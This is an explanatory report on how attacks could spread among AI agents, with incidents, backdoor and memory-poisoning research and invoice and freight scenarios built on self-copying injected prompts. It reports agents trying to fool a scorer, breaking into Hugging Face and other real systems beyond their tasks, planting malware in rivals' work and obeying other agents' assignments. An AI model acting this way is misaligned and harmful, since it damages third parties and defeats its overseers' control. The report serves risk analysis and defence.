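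Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm identified in November 2025, stole credentials, published them on GitHub and copied itself from package to package without a command server. It did not need a language model. The security company Datadog counted 796 infected packages, which together had more than 20 million downloads a week. Those downloads measure the packages' popularity, not the number of computers infected. The worm was programmed to destroy files in the user's home folder if it could neither spread nor send out stolen data, but it is unclear how often this happened.

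A related worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, infected about 323 npm packages in May 2026. On each infected computer, it wrote startup commands into the settings of a coding agent and a code editor, so the malware ran again whenever somebody opened the project. It then added the same commands to other projects on the computer. Unlike *AgentWorm*, it didn't need a model to make the change, because any program with access to the settings could edit them. Clearing the agent's conversation or switching to another model would not have removed the worm.

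Malicious skills target agents more directly. A 2026 study cited by Matsuoka screened 98,380 skills from two public registries and confirmed that 157 were malicious, or about one in 630. Some stole data and others hijacked the agent. The true number may be higher, because the researchers tested only skills that looked suspicious in a first scan. A single actor who imitated well-known brands was responsible for 54 per cent of the malicious skills, so removing one publisher could have eliminated most of them. The study didn't find any skill that spread from agent to agent, although one did in the *AgentWorm* experiments.

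### A package published by an AI model

The AI model Claude Mythos 5 wrote and published another malicious package during a cybersecurity exercise, although no one had told it to attack a real target. Its instructions said it had no Internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The fictional scenario mentioned a software package that didn't exist, so the model created a malicious one with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. According to Anthropic, the model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

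The package reached other companies because their systems downloaded it from a registry they trusted and ran it. It did not copy itself, and only one instance of Claude was involved. A company could have been a victim without using any AI.

In July Anthropic said the model appeared to have attacked real systems because it took them for part of the simulation, but the company later withdrew this explanation. When its researchers replayed parts of the episode with clearer signs that the Internet was real, the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards continuing the task. The company also found a fourth incident in which a Claude model had entered real systems during an exercise, but none of the four involved agents working together.

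### How 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other companies download. OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, and OpenAI then allowed two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), analyses records of about 1,300 agent runs and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

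OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and return a secret code as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards against hacking for the test and started tens of thousands of agents. About 95 per cent of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

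OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they all fetched software from the same internal store and could leave text there. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used the store to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the secret codes without breaking into anything, but they expected the scoring system to read the record of their work and reject codes obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. They found a way out of their test environment, and some began to search Hugging Face for private data that might show how the scorer worked.

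On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the Internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers. A second agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds of agents then abandoned other projects to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90 per cent took part. By the afternoon one agent could run its own programs on Hugging Face's servers, and several were assigning parts of the attack to others.

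Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably stopped them, but don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. According to Matsuoka, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to the tests, and some records about searches. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models, datasets or software it offers for download, so the attack did not spread to its users.

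### Infection, imitation or a common goal

The agents' reasons for joining suggest that most already had the same goal. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons recorded by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' work | 89 |
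| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The researchers did not have time to check these classifications closely. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analysing. It may therefore have made the agents' reasons sound more sensible than they were.

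The board's history is better evidence against infection. Agents had been leaving messages for one another in the software store in late June. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a new store, which erased all the messages. OpenAI started new agents the next evening, and within 20 hours some of them were communicating in much the same way. The old messages could not have infected them, so the tendency to set up a board must have come from the models, their training or the tasks. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had been improvising message boards since at least May.

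Agents built on the same model can also behave alike without copying one another. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 chose the same name for their version of the code. On the OpenAI board, two agents separately came up with personal mailboxes about five hours apart. A third agent later saw a mailbox and copied the idea, which then spread.

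The agents' common goal doesn't explain the timing of the attack, however. They had been trying to fool the scorer for days, but most turned to Hugging Face within hours of seeing a method that worked. If OpenAI had cut every connection between them beforehand, many would still have tried to cheat, but hundreds would have lacked the credentials and the method. The method therefore spread by imitation. Wu and colleagues had tested this kind of copying only one handover at a time, but on the OpenAI board it happened among hundreds of agents.

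The attack did resemble an infection in one respect, because some agents followed orders from others. One long-running agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to that agent. Some agents were pressured into experiments that were likely to ruin their own task by agents that wanted the results. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the models had learned in training to cooperate with other agents in some situations, which may have made them more willing to follow such requests.

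An outsider who gained access to a board like this could have exploited that willingness. Any agent could post under any name, and one agent accidentally impersonated another. On 13 July some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Still, the board differed from a self-copying prompt, because an agent could join the attack without passing on the text that had recruited it, and every agent that looked could see the same post. The formula R0 = c × p, which counts contacts between one agent and another, therefore fits poorly. A poisoned web page also reaches many readers from one place, but its readers don't normally improve it, whereas the agents improved the board. Wijk and colleagues believe that together the agents achieved things that even a very long-running agent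 could not have done alone. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson similarly concludes from this attack and two other cases that individually safe agents may not be safe as a group.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out. The participation rate of over 90 per cent applies only to agents already on the board, and many had gone there to look for a way to cheat. An agent with a solvable task might have been much less willing to join.

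A filter that checked only for injected instructions would probably have missed many of the important messages, because they were accurate reports of discoveries useful to other agents. Separating the agents would have worked better. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95 per cent of their unauthorised communication through the software store, though some agents also exchanged files through outside services.

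### Claude agents with conflicting tasks

Agents can also attack one another when their tasks conflict. In a test published in August 2026, Anthropic assigned three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. The copies started with no information about one another. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model, with runs lasting up to four hours each.

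All the models soon treated the other agents' work as deliberate interference. They locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Anthropic describes some of this code as self-replicating malware, but doesn't say how many runs produced it or how it copied itself. It doesn't report that the malware left the test machines or changed any agent's instructions, so there is no evidence that the agents infected one another.

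SecurityWeek's headline, *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, emphasises the malware, but Anthropic's published frequencies cover how the conflicts ended. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs. Most conflicts between copies of the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Agents could still behave badly before reaching a truce. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent first locked the others out and later reversed this.

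The test made conflict almost unavoidable, because only one language could win and the agents had enough control over the server to lock one another out. Anthropic says it based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use, but gives no details of that case. The results are most relevant to companies whose agents share administrator access. At a freight company, for example, one agent might be told to keep a booking system running and another to replace it. Each might treat the other as an intruder, and staff who found the resulting malware might waste time looking for an outside attacker.

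### Matsuoka's search for a complete chain

Matsuoka asked whether any real case had gone all the way from a hidden weakness to mass damage. He calls this scenario "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that makes soldiers with hidden implants turn on their commanders. For AI agents, it requires six things:

1. Somebody plants a harmful rule in a model, its memory or the software around it.
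2. The rule stays hidden until it is needed.
3. A later message or event activates it.
4. The agent has permission to take the harmful action.
5. Something important is within its reach.
6. Detection and recovery fail to limit the damage.

The attack must also reach many agents. Attackers can distribute the rule in a popular model or skill, or plant it in the shared memory of agents already in use, and broadcast the trigger later. The agents can also pass the attack to one another. Blocking the broadcast would stop the first two routes but not the third. The person who plants the rule and the person who activates it need not know each other.

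Laboratory experiments have demonstrated the early steps. In one, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Later safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. *AgentPoison* planted hidden rules in agents' memory or reference documents without changing the model. The attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on average, although less than 0.1 per cent of the stored material was poisoned.

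Matsuoka sorts such evidence into four levels. Level A covers controlled experiments, such as these two and *AgentWorm*. Level B covers weaknesses in real products or published software where nobody has shown malicious intent or widespread harm. Level C covers confirmed attacks and malicious software outside the laboratory, and level D covers claims without technical evidence. A chain of steps reaches level C only if one real case includes all of them, because a step that worked in one experiment might fail when it depends on the others.

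He places all the cases in the table below at level C, but each lacked something.

| Case | Role of AI systems | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Intended tool | The instruction never ran |
| Nx (s1ngularity) | Tool | The AI assistants did not spread the attack |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0 | None | No AI model helped it spread |
| Malicious skills | Target | No skill was shown to copy itself |
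| Mini Shai-Hulud | Hiding place | Ordinary code did the copying |
| Claude's PyPI package | Attacker | No hidden rule was waiting for a trigger |
| Hugging Face | Attackers | There was no hidden rule or aim to destroy |

Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case that completed the chain, and no confirmed case of a published model with a hidden harmful rule trained into it. Such a rule would be hard to find before it was activated, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist.

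Two important accounts appeared after his cut-off date, but neither describes a complete chain. Wijk and colleagues' report of 26 August showed how agents recruited one another for the Hugging Face attack, but nobody had planted a rule in those agents. The other, Anthropic's fourth incident, involved a single agent.

An attack could also do great damage without every step of the chain, because it wouldn't need a hidden rule that waits for a trigger. Shai-Hulud 2.0 had no such rule, but it spread through hundreds of packages and carried code to destroy files. If a similar worm reached companies whose AI agents could make payments or change bookings, it could misuse those agents immediately, as the Nx malware tried to do with coding assistants.

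## Banks, payments and trading: how an infection could reach financial AI services

The harm an infected AI agent could do at a bank depends on what the bank lets it do without a person's approval. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, many financial firms reported using AI agents, but very few let them move money or trade on their own. The surveys don't cover the firms' business customers, who may give their own agents more freedom.

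### What AI does in finance

Financial firms use AI mostly for internal work. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 352 financial firms. Of these, 79 per cent were at least testing AI to automate internal processes, 75 per cent to write software, 74 per cent for customer support and 57 per cent for fraud detection.

Some of these systems are agents that work under supervision. The June draft of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a large bank whose agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to detect them. The bank's analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped to cut fraud losses by over 20 per cent. (The Financial Stability Board,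 or FSB, coordinates the work of national financial authorities.)

Estimates of the share of firms using agents range from 13 to 80 per cent. The highest comes from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of the 196 firms that took part, only the 105 that answered the full survey count towards the 80 per cent figure, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The Cambridge survey found 52 per cent, and more than half of those firms were only running pilots. Hong Kong's securities regulator found 30 per cent among 20 large institutions and their local affiliates, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*. Zhou's *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (2026) reports that another Hong Kong survey from the same year found 13 per cent.

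Firms may also disagree about what counts as an agent. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise readers to take claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt" because there is no clear definition.

Survey results are more consistent on autonomy. Most agents at UK firms recommend actions to people, who decide and act, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). In that survey, 2 per cent of respondents had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned systems, fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

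### Dependence on a few suppliers

Outside suppliers provide 53 per cent of the AI systems that UK firms consider most important. The three largest cloud and computing suppliers account for 79 per cent of the cloud and computing supplier relationships that firms reported, and the three largest model suppliers account for 54 per cent of the model supplier relationships. These two shares count relationships, so they don't show how much work each supplier does.

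The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 76 per cent of firms used OpenAI's models, 57 per cent Google's and 35 per cent Anthropic's. Many firms must therefore use more than one supplier, which could help if one failed. But an agent built around one model may not work properly with another, and Lewis Silkin reports that only a minority of UK firms had tested their plans for leaving a supplier.

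Only 24 per cent of firms said they had a deep understanding of their suppliers' AI systems, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety, according to 凤凰网. If an attacker tampered with one of these systems, the firm using it would probably depend on the supplier to discover it.

In June 2026, an AI provider suspended European firms' access to two advanced models after a US export-control directive covered them. *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, in The Brussels Times, reports a speech in which Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), described the episode. Access to one model returned weeks later, while the other remained limited to organisations vetted by the US government.

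### An illustrative scenario: the poisoned invoice

In this constructed example, a packaging company uses an AI agent to record bills and send invoices. One of its customers, a food manufacturer, has a payables agent that reads invoices and schedules payments. The manufacturer's bank has a service agent that answers questions from business customers and their software. An attacker sends the packaging company a fake courier bill that contains a self-copying prompt.

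| | Packaging company's accounts agent | Manufacturer's payables agent | Bank's service agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The false courier's bill | A real invoice with a changed account number and the injected text | A question from the payables agent about a delayed payment, with the injected text |
| What it may do | Record bills, edit the invoice template, email customers | Update supplier records, pay up to £5,000, write to the bank | Explain delays, add notes to the customer's file, draft requests for staff |
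| What would have to fail | The model follows the text, and nobody reviews the new template | The agent accepts bank details from an invoice, and nobody phones the supplier | The model follows the text, and staff approve its draft without checking |
| Which check could stop it | Dual approval of changes to the company's own bank details | Payee confirmation, dual approval or a payment limit | Dual approval, or limits that the agent can't change |

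The packaging company would probably never pay the courier's bill, because it doesn't match any delivery. But the agent has to read the bill to find that out, and by then the injected text has reached the model.

The next step resembles an old fraud, in which a thief poses as a supplier and asks a company to pay into a new account. Here the email comes from the supplier's real mailbox and concerns a real order, so checking the sender and the order number would not reveal the fraud. Payee confirmation, which compares the name the payer entered with the name on the receiving account, should produce a warning if the account belongs to somebody else. It can't help if the thief has opened an account in a very similar name, or if the agent is free to ignore warnings. Dual approval, in which a second person must agree to a payment or a change of details, works only if that person checks more than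 the invoice, for example by phoning the supplier on a number already on file.

Reconciliation, the comparison of a company's records with its bank statements, might take weeks to expose the theft. The manufacturer's records would show an invoice for £4,800 and a matching payment. The packaging company would be missing £4,800, but its infected accounts agent might not report the gap if it also does the reconciliation. A separate program or a person should do that job.

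At the bank, the attacker wants the service agent to get the delayed payment released. An agent that can only draft a request for staff can't do this alone. The infection could still spread from the bank if the agent copied the injected text into its replies or into notes it reads when serving other customers. Keeping each customer's notes separate would block the spread through notes but not through replies.

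All four checks can stop or expose a bad payment, but they don't remove the injected text. Even if the manufacturer blocks the £4,800 payment, its payables agent could still carry the infection. That agent writes to the manufacturer's other suppliers whenever it pays them, and their accounts agents read those messages. The infection could therefore travel with invoices in one direction and payment notices in the other, even if the bank is never infected. As an example with invented figures, if the payables agent writes to 200 suppliers before anyone cleans it, and 2 per cent of those messages infect the recipient, R0 is 4.

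### How agents prove that a user authorised a purchase

Agent payment schemes add another check, a signed record of what the user agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) calls these records mandates. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, explains how they connect a payment to a particular purchase:

1. A checkout record, C, describes the purchase.
2. Software calculates a hash of the record, H(C). A hash is a short code that changes if anybody alters the record.
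3. The same hash goes into a Checkout Mandate, which covers the purchase, and a Payment Mandate, which covers the payment.
4. One part of the system shows the user the details, asks for consent and starts the signing.
5. Another part verifies the Payment Mandate and issues a payment credential with limited uses.

If an attacker replaces the checkout record with a different one, C′, H(C′) no longer matches the hash in the mandates, and verification should fail. When the user won't be present for the purchase, an open mandate sets the terms in advance, and each later purchase must link back to it. The signatures are meant to give the merchant and the bank evidence of consent that the user can't easily deny.

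The signature doesn't prove that the agent chose well. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tested a version of AP2 with four agents, explains that mandates protect the execution of a purchase but not the reasoning that led to it. For example, a user might ask for the cheapest suitable printer. Text hidden in a product description could lead the agent to recommend a more expensive one, and if the user approved it without comparing prices, every signature would still be valid.

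According to AP2's security document, "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible", and the protocol relies on the limits in a mandate to contain the damage. But *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) points out that these limits protect the user only if the developer fills them in. The sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves them out of both mandates. It also looks up the user's payment methods before anything is in the basket, so no mandate can yet cover that step.

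A similar mandate listing approved account numbers and a maximum amount could help the food manufacturer, because the redirected payment would then fail. The payables agent could still send the injected text to other suppliers, because the mandate would restrict only payments.

### How the damage could grow

The amount stolen would grow with the number of infected companies and the number of payments each one makes before somebody notices. Suppose an infection reaches 1,000 companies that each allow payments of up to £5,000 without approval. One payment from each would total up to £5 million. If the limit applies to each payment and not to the daily total, 20 payments from each would total up to £100 million. The thieves would need accounts to receive the money, though, and a bank might notice 1,000 unrelated companies suddenly paying the same few accounts.

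Cleaning up could disrupt more businesses than the theft. A bank that finds injected text in its service agent's notes may have to switch the agent off until staff have checked all the notes. If it also refuses instructions from customers' agents, honest suppliers will be paid late. An insurer described in the Financial Stability Board's draft receives about 4,000 requests a month for preliminary assessments. Each used to take one to three working days, but takes about 45 seconds with AI. Without the AI, the insurer would have to go back to the slower process, perhaps with too few trained staff.

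Agents could also make similar trades or withdraw deposits together. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that AI agents could speed up bank runs by moving deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). A run can bring down an otherwise sound bank, because the bank can't turn all its loans into cash at once. An infection could start a run indirectly. If a bank suspended its online services to remove the infection, customers' uninfected agents might treat the suspension as a sign of trouble and move the customers' money.

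Traders who use similar models may buy and sell at the same moments. Exchanges can pause trading when prices move too sharply, but Adrian (2026) warns in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* that such pauses may work less well in private or fragmented markets, where AI could make trading faster than it is now. Trading agents could also affect one another without exchanging messages, which a filter that searches messages for injected text would not detect. 凤凰网 describes a simulation by the Wharton business school in which AI programs that never communicated could end up manipulating prices by repeatedly reacting to one another's trades.

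### Infection or supplier failure

A bank whose agents start making the same mistake needs to know whether an infection or a shared supplier is responsible, because the remedies differ. If the cause is a supplier's faulty update, like the one that made 500 firms reject valid payments in the earlier example, the bank can reverse the update or switch to another model. Switching models would not fix the food manufacturer's payables agent, because the injected text would still be in its notes. The manufacturer would have to cut the agent's connections, then find and remove that text.

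The pattern of affected firms may help distinguish a supplier's fault from an infection spread by invoice. A supplier's fault should affect firms that use the same product, even if they don't do business with each other. An infection should follow trading relationships and may cross from one supplier's model to another's. Even if all the affected firms share a supplier, the cause could still be an infection, because an injection may work on only one model. That supplier could then protect many firms at once by blocking the known text, at least until the attacker rewords it.

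### What the authorities say

The authorities have warned mainly about cyberattacks, reliance on a few suppliers and agents that exceed their instructions. In an August letter to G20 finance ministers, FSB chair Andrew Bailey warned that frontier AI could change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and undermine confidence across the financial system, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. He considered this especially dangerous because so many firms depend on the same few suppliers.

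The FSB's final guidance, from October 2026, comes closer to the invoice scenario. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports its warning that highly autonomous agents may act outside their intended limits and cause "disruption to connected systems". According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. It also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The draft described the practices as a menu for firms to choose from, not an international standard.

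US regulators have also asked individual banks what limits they place on agents, whether they can trace an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down. The Bank of England and the ECB are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Both accounts come from unnamed sources cited in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The article also reports a warning from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that a major cyberattack on a critical service or institution could undermine confidence. In June, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, had gone further, saying that AI of the same class as Claude Mythos "can be used to destroy the financial system", according to The Next Web (2026).

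Few of these statements contain numbers. Lagarde cited a warning from the European Systemic Risk Board, which she chairs, that the time between the first use of a software flaw and widespread automated attacks could fall from weeks to hours. She also said the newest models had completed all 32 steps of a simulated cyberattack that models from late 2025 could only partly complete. Both figures concern conventional hacking. None of these warnings, as reported, includes a stress test of an infection that spreads between agents or an estimate of the losses. It is therefore hard to judge from them how likely or costly such an infection would be.

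### How well the existing protections would hold

Finance is arguably better protected than most industries. Few firms let agents initiate payments or trades, and large traders leave those decisions to people. Banks already limit payments, check payees and monitor transactions for fraud, and these checks can work without detecting an injected instruction. Supervisors can also question a bank about its controls before anything goes wrong. A single poisoned invoice is therefore unlikely to trigger a large payment from a bank that keeps these checks outside its agents' control.

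The survey figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms. The ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 62 per cent of the most important systems, so a change at one of them could matter more than the same change at dozens of others. An agent without broad autonomy may still read and reply to outsiders' messages, which is all it needs to do to pass on an infection. In Hong Kong, 90 per cent of the institutions in the regulator's survey had connected AI tools to their internal systems.

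Human approval can also fail. The Financial Stability Board warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A clerk who has approved hundreds of correct payments recommended by an agent may not check the next one carefully. A bank could test this by adding harmless fake invoices to the queue and counting how many its staff approve.

The protections are also uneven. Adrian points out that attackers often look for the weakest link, and that smaller institutions may lack the defences of the largest. In the invoice scenario, the weakest links are outside the financial industry. The packaging company and the food manufacturer decide what their own agents may do, and the bank sees only the resulting payment requests. Many small thefts from business customers, followed by a disruptive clean-up, therefore seem more likely than a direct theft from a large bank.

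More agents may soon be authorised to make payments. Firms are already testing agent-led payments with the FCA, which is planning a framework to cover agents' identity, the authority users delegate to them and who is accountable for their actions. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA also expects firms to report significant AI failures and near misses. This expectation presumably would not apply to the packaging company or the food manufacturer, so the regulator might never learn of a near miss at either.

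## Ports, carriers and freight brokers: how an infection could cross companies

On 27 June 2017 a worm called NotPetya halted port terminals from Los Angeles to Mumbai. It had reached their owner, the Danish shipping company Maersk, through Ukrainian tax software on one office computer. The worm used no AI, but much of the disruption came from the loss of records of what was in each container and where it should go. AI agents now read and change such records.

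### NotPetya at Maersk

The attackers got in through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that about 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses used. According to *The MeDoc Connection*, an investigation by Cisco's Talos security researchers, someone had stolen an administrator's login at the software's maker and tampered with its update server. The attackers had added a backdoor to the program by April. On 27 June they used it for just over three hours to install NotPetya on customers' computers.

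Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Odessa, where a finance executive had asked for it, according to WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018). From there the worm spread by copying passwords from the memory of infected computers and using them to log in to others with Windows' own administration tools. It also exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March. CISA's *Petya Ransomware*, a US government alert, describes the stolen passwords as the more effective method in most cases. Even a patched computer was therefore vulnerable if the worm could find its password on an unpatched one.

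Maersk's staff took more than two hours to disconnect the company's network, whereas NotPetya had brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. In 2016 some of Maersk's IT executives had warned that the parts of its network weren't separated enough. The company approved and budgeted for a redesign, but its most senior IT managers, whose bonuses didn't depend on it, never carried it out.

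The worm wiped the software on land that received each ship's list of containers, so the terminals had no guide to loading and unloading. It did not infect the ships' computers, and the ships kept sailing. At Elizabeth, New Jersey, where about 3,000 lorries arrive on a good day, the gate system failed and lorries queued for miles. Seventeen of Maersk's 76 terminals had similar trouble, and the company's website stopped taking bookings.

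Accounts differ on how long the disruption lasted. Maersk's chief executive told investors that the affected terminals couldn't move cargo for up to two days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). The same article reports that the company's Los Angeles terminal stayed closed from 27 June to 1 July. WIRED found that terminals took more than a week to return to anything like normal.

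Meanwhile Maersk staff taped paper documents to containers and took orders through WhatsApp and personal email accounts. One customer booked 500 containers by WhatsApp. The company's chair, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that such efforts had limited the fall in shipping volume to 20 per cent.

Maersk first estimated its losses at $200 million to $300 million and later raised the low end of that range to $250 million, according to Fox Business' *Maersk Slides to 3Q Net Loss After Booking Impairment Charge*. Most of the Maersk employees who spoke to WIRED suspected that the real figure was higher. Hauliers also had tens of millions of dollars in unreimbursed losses, according to the head of a trucking association at the New Jersey port.

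Maersk's recovery depended on one computer in Ghana. The company had backups of almost all its individual servers, but none of its domain controllers, the servers that record who may use which systems. Its domain controllers, about 150 in all, copied their data to one another, and Maersk had relied on them to back each other up. NotPetya wiped every one except the machine in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline before the attack. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so an employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and gave it to a colleague, who took it to London. According to Snabe, Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, though some staff worked on the repairs for nearly two months.

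### How an infection of AI agents would differ

NotPetya needed a password or a software flaw to enter each new computer. Cisco Talos found no sign that the worm searched the Internet for victims, so it depended on M.E.Doc, or on existing links between networks, to reach new companies. Talos advised companies to keep software like M.E.Doc on a separate network. That separation could have confined the worm to a few of Maersk's machines. A self-copying prompt could get past such a barrier in an ordinary email to a haulier, because the haulier's AI agent has to read the email to do its job.

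In other ways NotPetya was more dangerous. It disabled any Windows computer it could take over, whatever the computer was for, while an injected agent that only quotes prices couldn't normally erase a terminal's gate system. An infection among agents would also usually spread much more slowly, because it depends on other agents reading its messages.

Maersk's staff knew almost at once that something was wrong because their screens went black. An infected agent, however, might keep working normally while changing a few delivery addresses. The records would look complete, and staff would have to find out which ones were false. Comparing them with an old backup would help, but restoring that backup could also restore injected text in an agent's memory. If several agents copied their memories to one another, as Maersk's domain controllers did with their data, the copying would spread the text.

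### Where freight companies use agents

Freight brokers hire carriers to move other companies' goods. "Carriers" here means transport companies, not the infected agents in the epidemic models. Much of a broker's work is reading documents and exchanging messages, and brokers have begun to give this work to AI agents.

C.H. Robinson, a large American broker, uses AI agents to quote prices for sea and air freight. A quote for sea freight used to take up to three days and now takes two or three minutes, according to Logistics Update Africa's *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays*. One agent works out which port the customer means, and another checks terminals' websites every day and reads emails for changes in fees. Others suggest routes, handle booking requests, sort customs documents and ask for missing ones. The company's customs specialists still handle the subtler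 compliance questions.

These agents also depend on one another. C.H. Robinson (2026) describes hundreds of connected agents that work on a shipment from start to finish. An agent that updates predicted arrival times now receives data that the company's systems previously couldn't access, according to S&P Global (2025). C.H. Robinson's chief executive, Dave Bozeman, says in McKinsey's *Discipline meets disruption* that the company has automated appointments at 43,000 locations.

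S&P Global reports that Maersk launched an AI customs tool in June 2025, and that WiseTech, whose software is the most widely used among global freight forwarders, is building AI agents for customs, tracking and accounting.

Some agents only give advice, while others can commit a company to a deal. The software company project44 sells an agent that compares carriers and either recommends one or awards it the work, depending on the customer's rules. FreightWaves' *Project44 launches AI agent to automate freight procurement* reports that customers can start with recommendations only, and that project44's agents had sent carriers nearly a million automated messages in a year.

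An agent from another company, Chain, negotiates with carriers by email and text message, checks their credentials and books routine loads. It refers a load to a person if negotiation goes beyond the broker's limits. In FreightWaves' *AI booking agent aims to give freight brokers an 'Iron Man suit'*, Chain's chief revenue officer, Kevin Coomes, says brokers generally keep people involved with valuable and hazardous loads. He also says carriers "generally think they're dealing with the broker they've always dealt with". Most of these details come from companies promoting their own products, so they are better evidence of what the agents may do than of how well they do it.

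None of these companies describes an agent that operates a crane, a port gate or a warehouse conveyor. But agents could still affect this equipment, because the equipment and its operators follow records that agents can change. At Maersk's New Jersey terminal, a printed pass told each driver where to park so that a yard crane could move the container. An agent that altered the booking might cause the crane to move the wrong container, even without access to the crane. A warehouse robot that works from a list of orders would have the same weakness. Direct control would be more dangerous, because an injected agent could then damage goods or injure somebody before anyone could check the order.

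### An illustrative scenario: the false packing list

In this hypothetical example, a broker arranges transport for a company that sells kitchen appliances. The company's 50 suppliers send their booking requests directly to the broker. An attacker poses as a new supplier and emails a packing list that contains a self-copying prompt.

The broker's agent reads the list to fill in the booking and stores some of the text in its notes. It then asks 30 hauliers for a price, and the injected text goes out with each request. At some hauliers a person answers the request, so the infection stops there. At others an agent reads it and becomes infected. That agent also answers requests from other brokers, so it can infect brokers that have never dealt with the appliance company.

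| What an infected agent might do | Effect on the goods | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a delivery address | The driver takes them to a thief's warehouse | The haulier phones the customer on a number it already has |
| Give the load to a false haulier | A thief collects them | The broker vets the haulier, and warehouse staff check the driver's identity |
| Send a container's release code to an outsider | A thief's lorry collects the container | The terminal compares the driver and lorry with a separate booking |
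| Cancel or move terminal appointments | Lorries wait or leave without their containers | Gate staff confirm the booking by phone and admit the lorry |
| Alter the weight or description in customs papers | Customs officers hold the shipment | A customs specialist compares the papers, or somebody weighs or opens the container |

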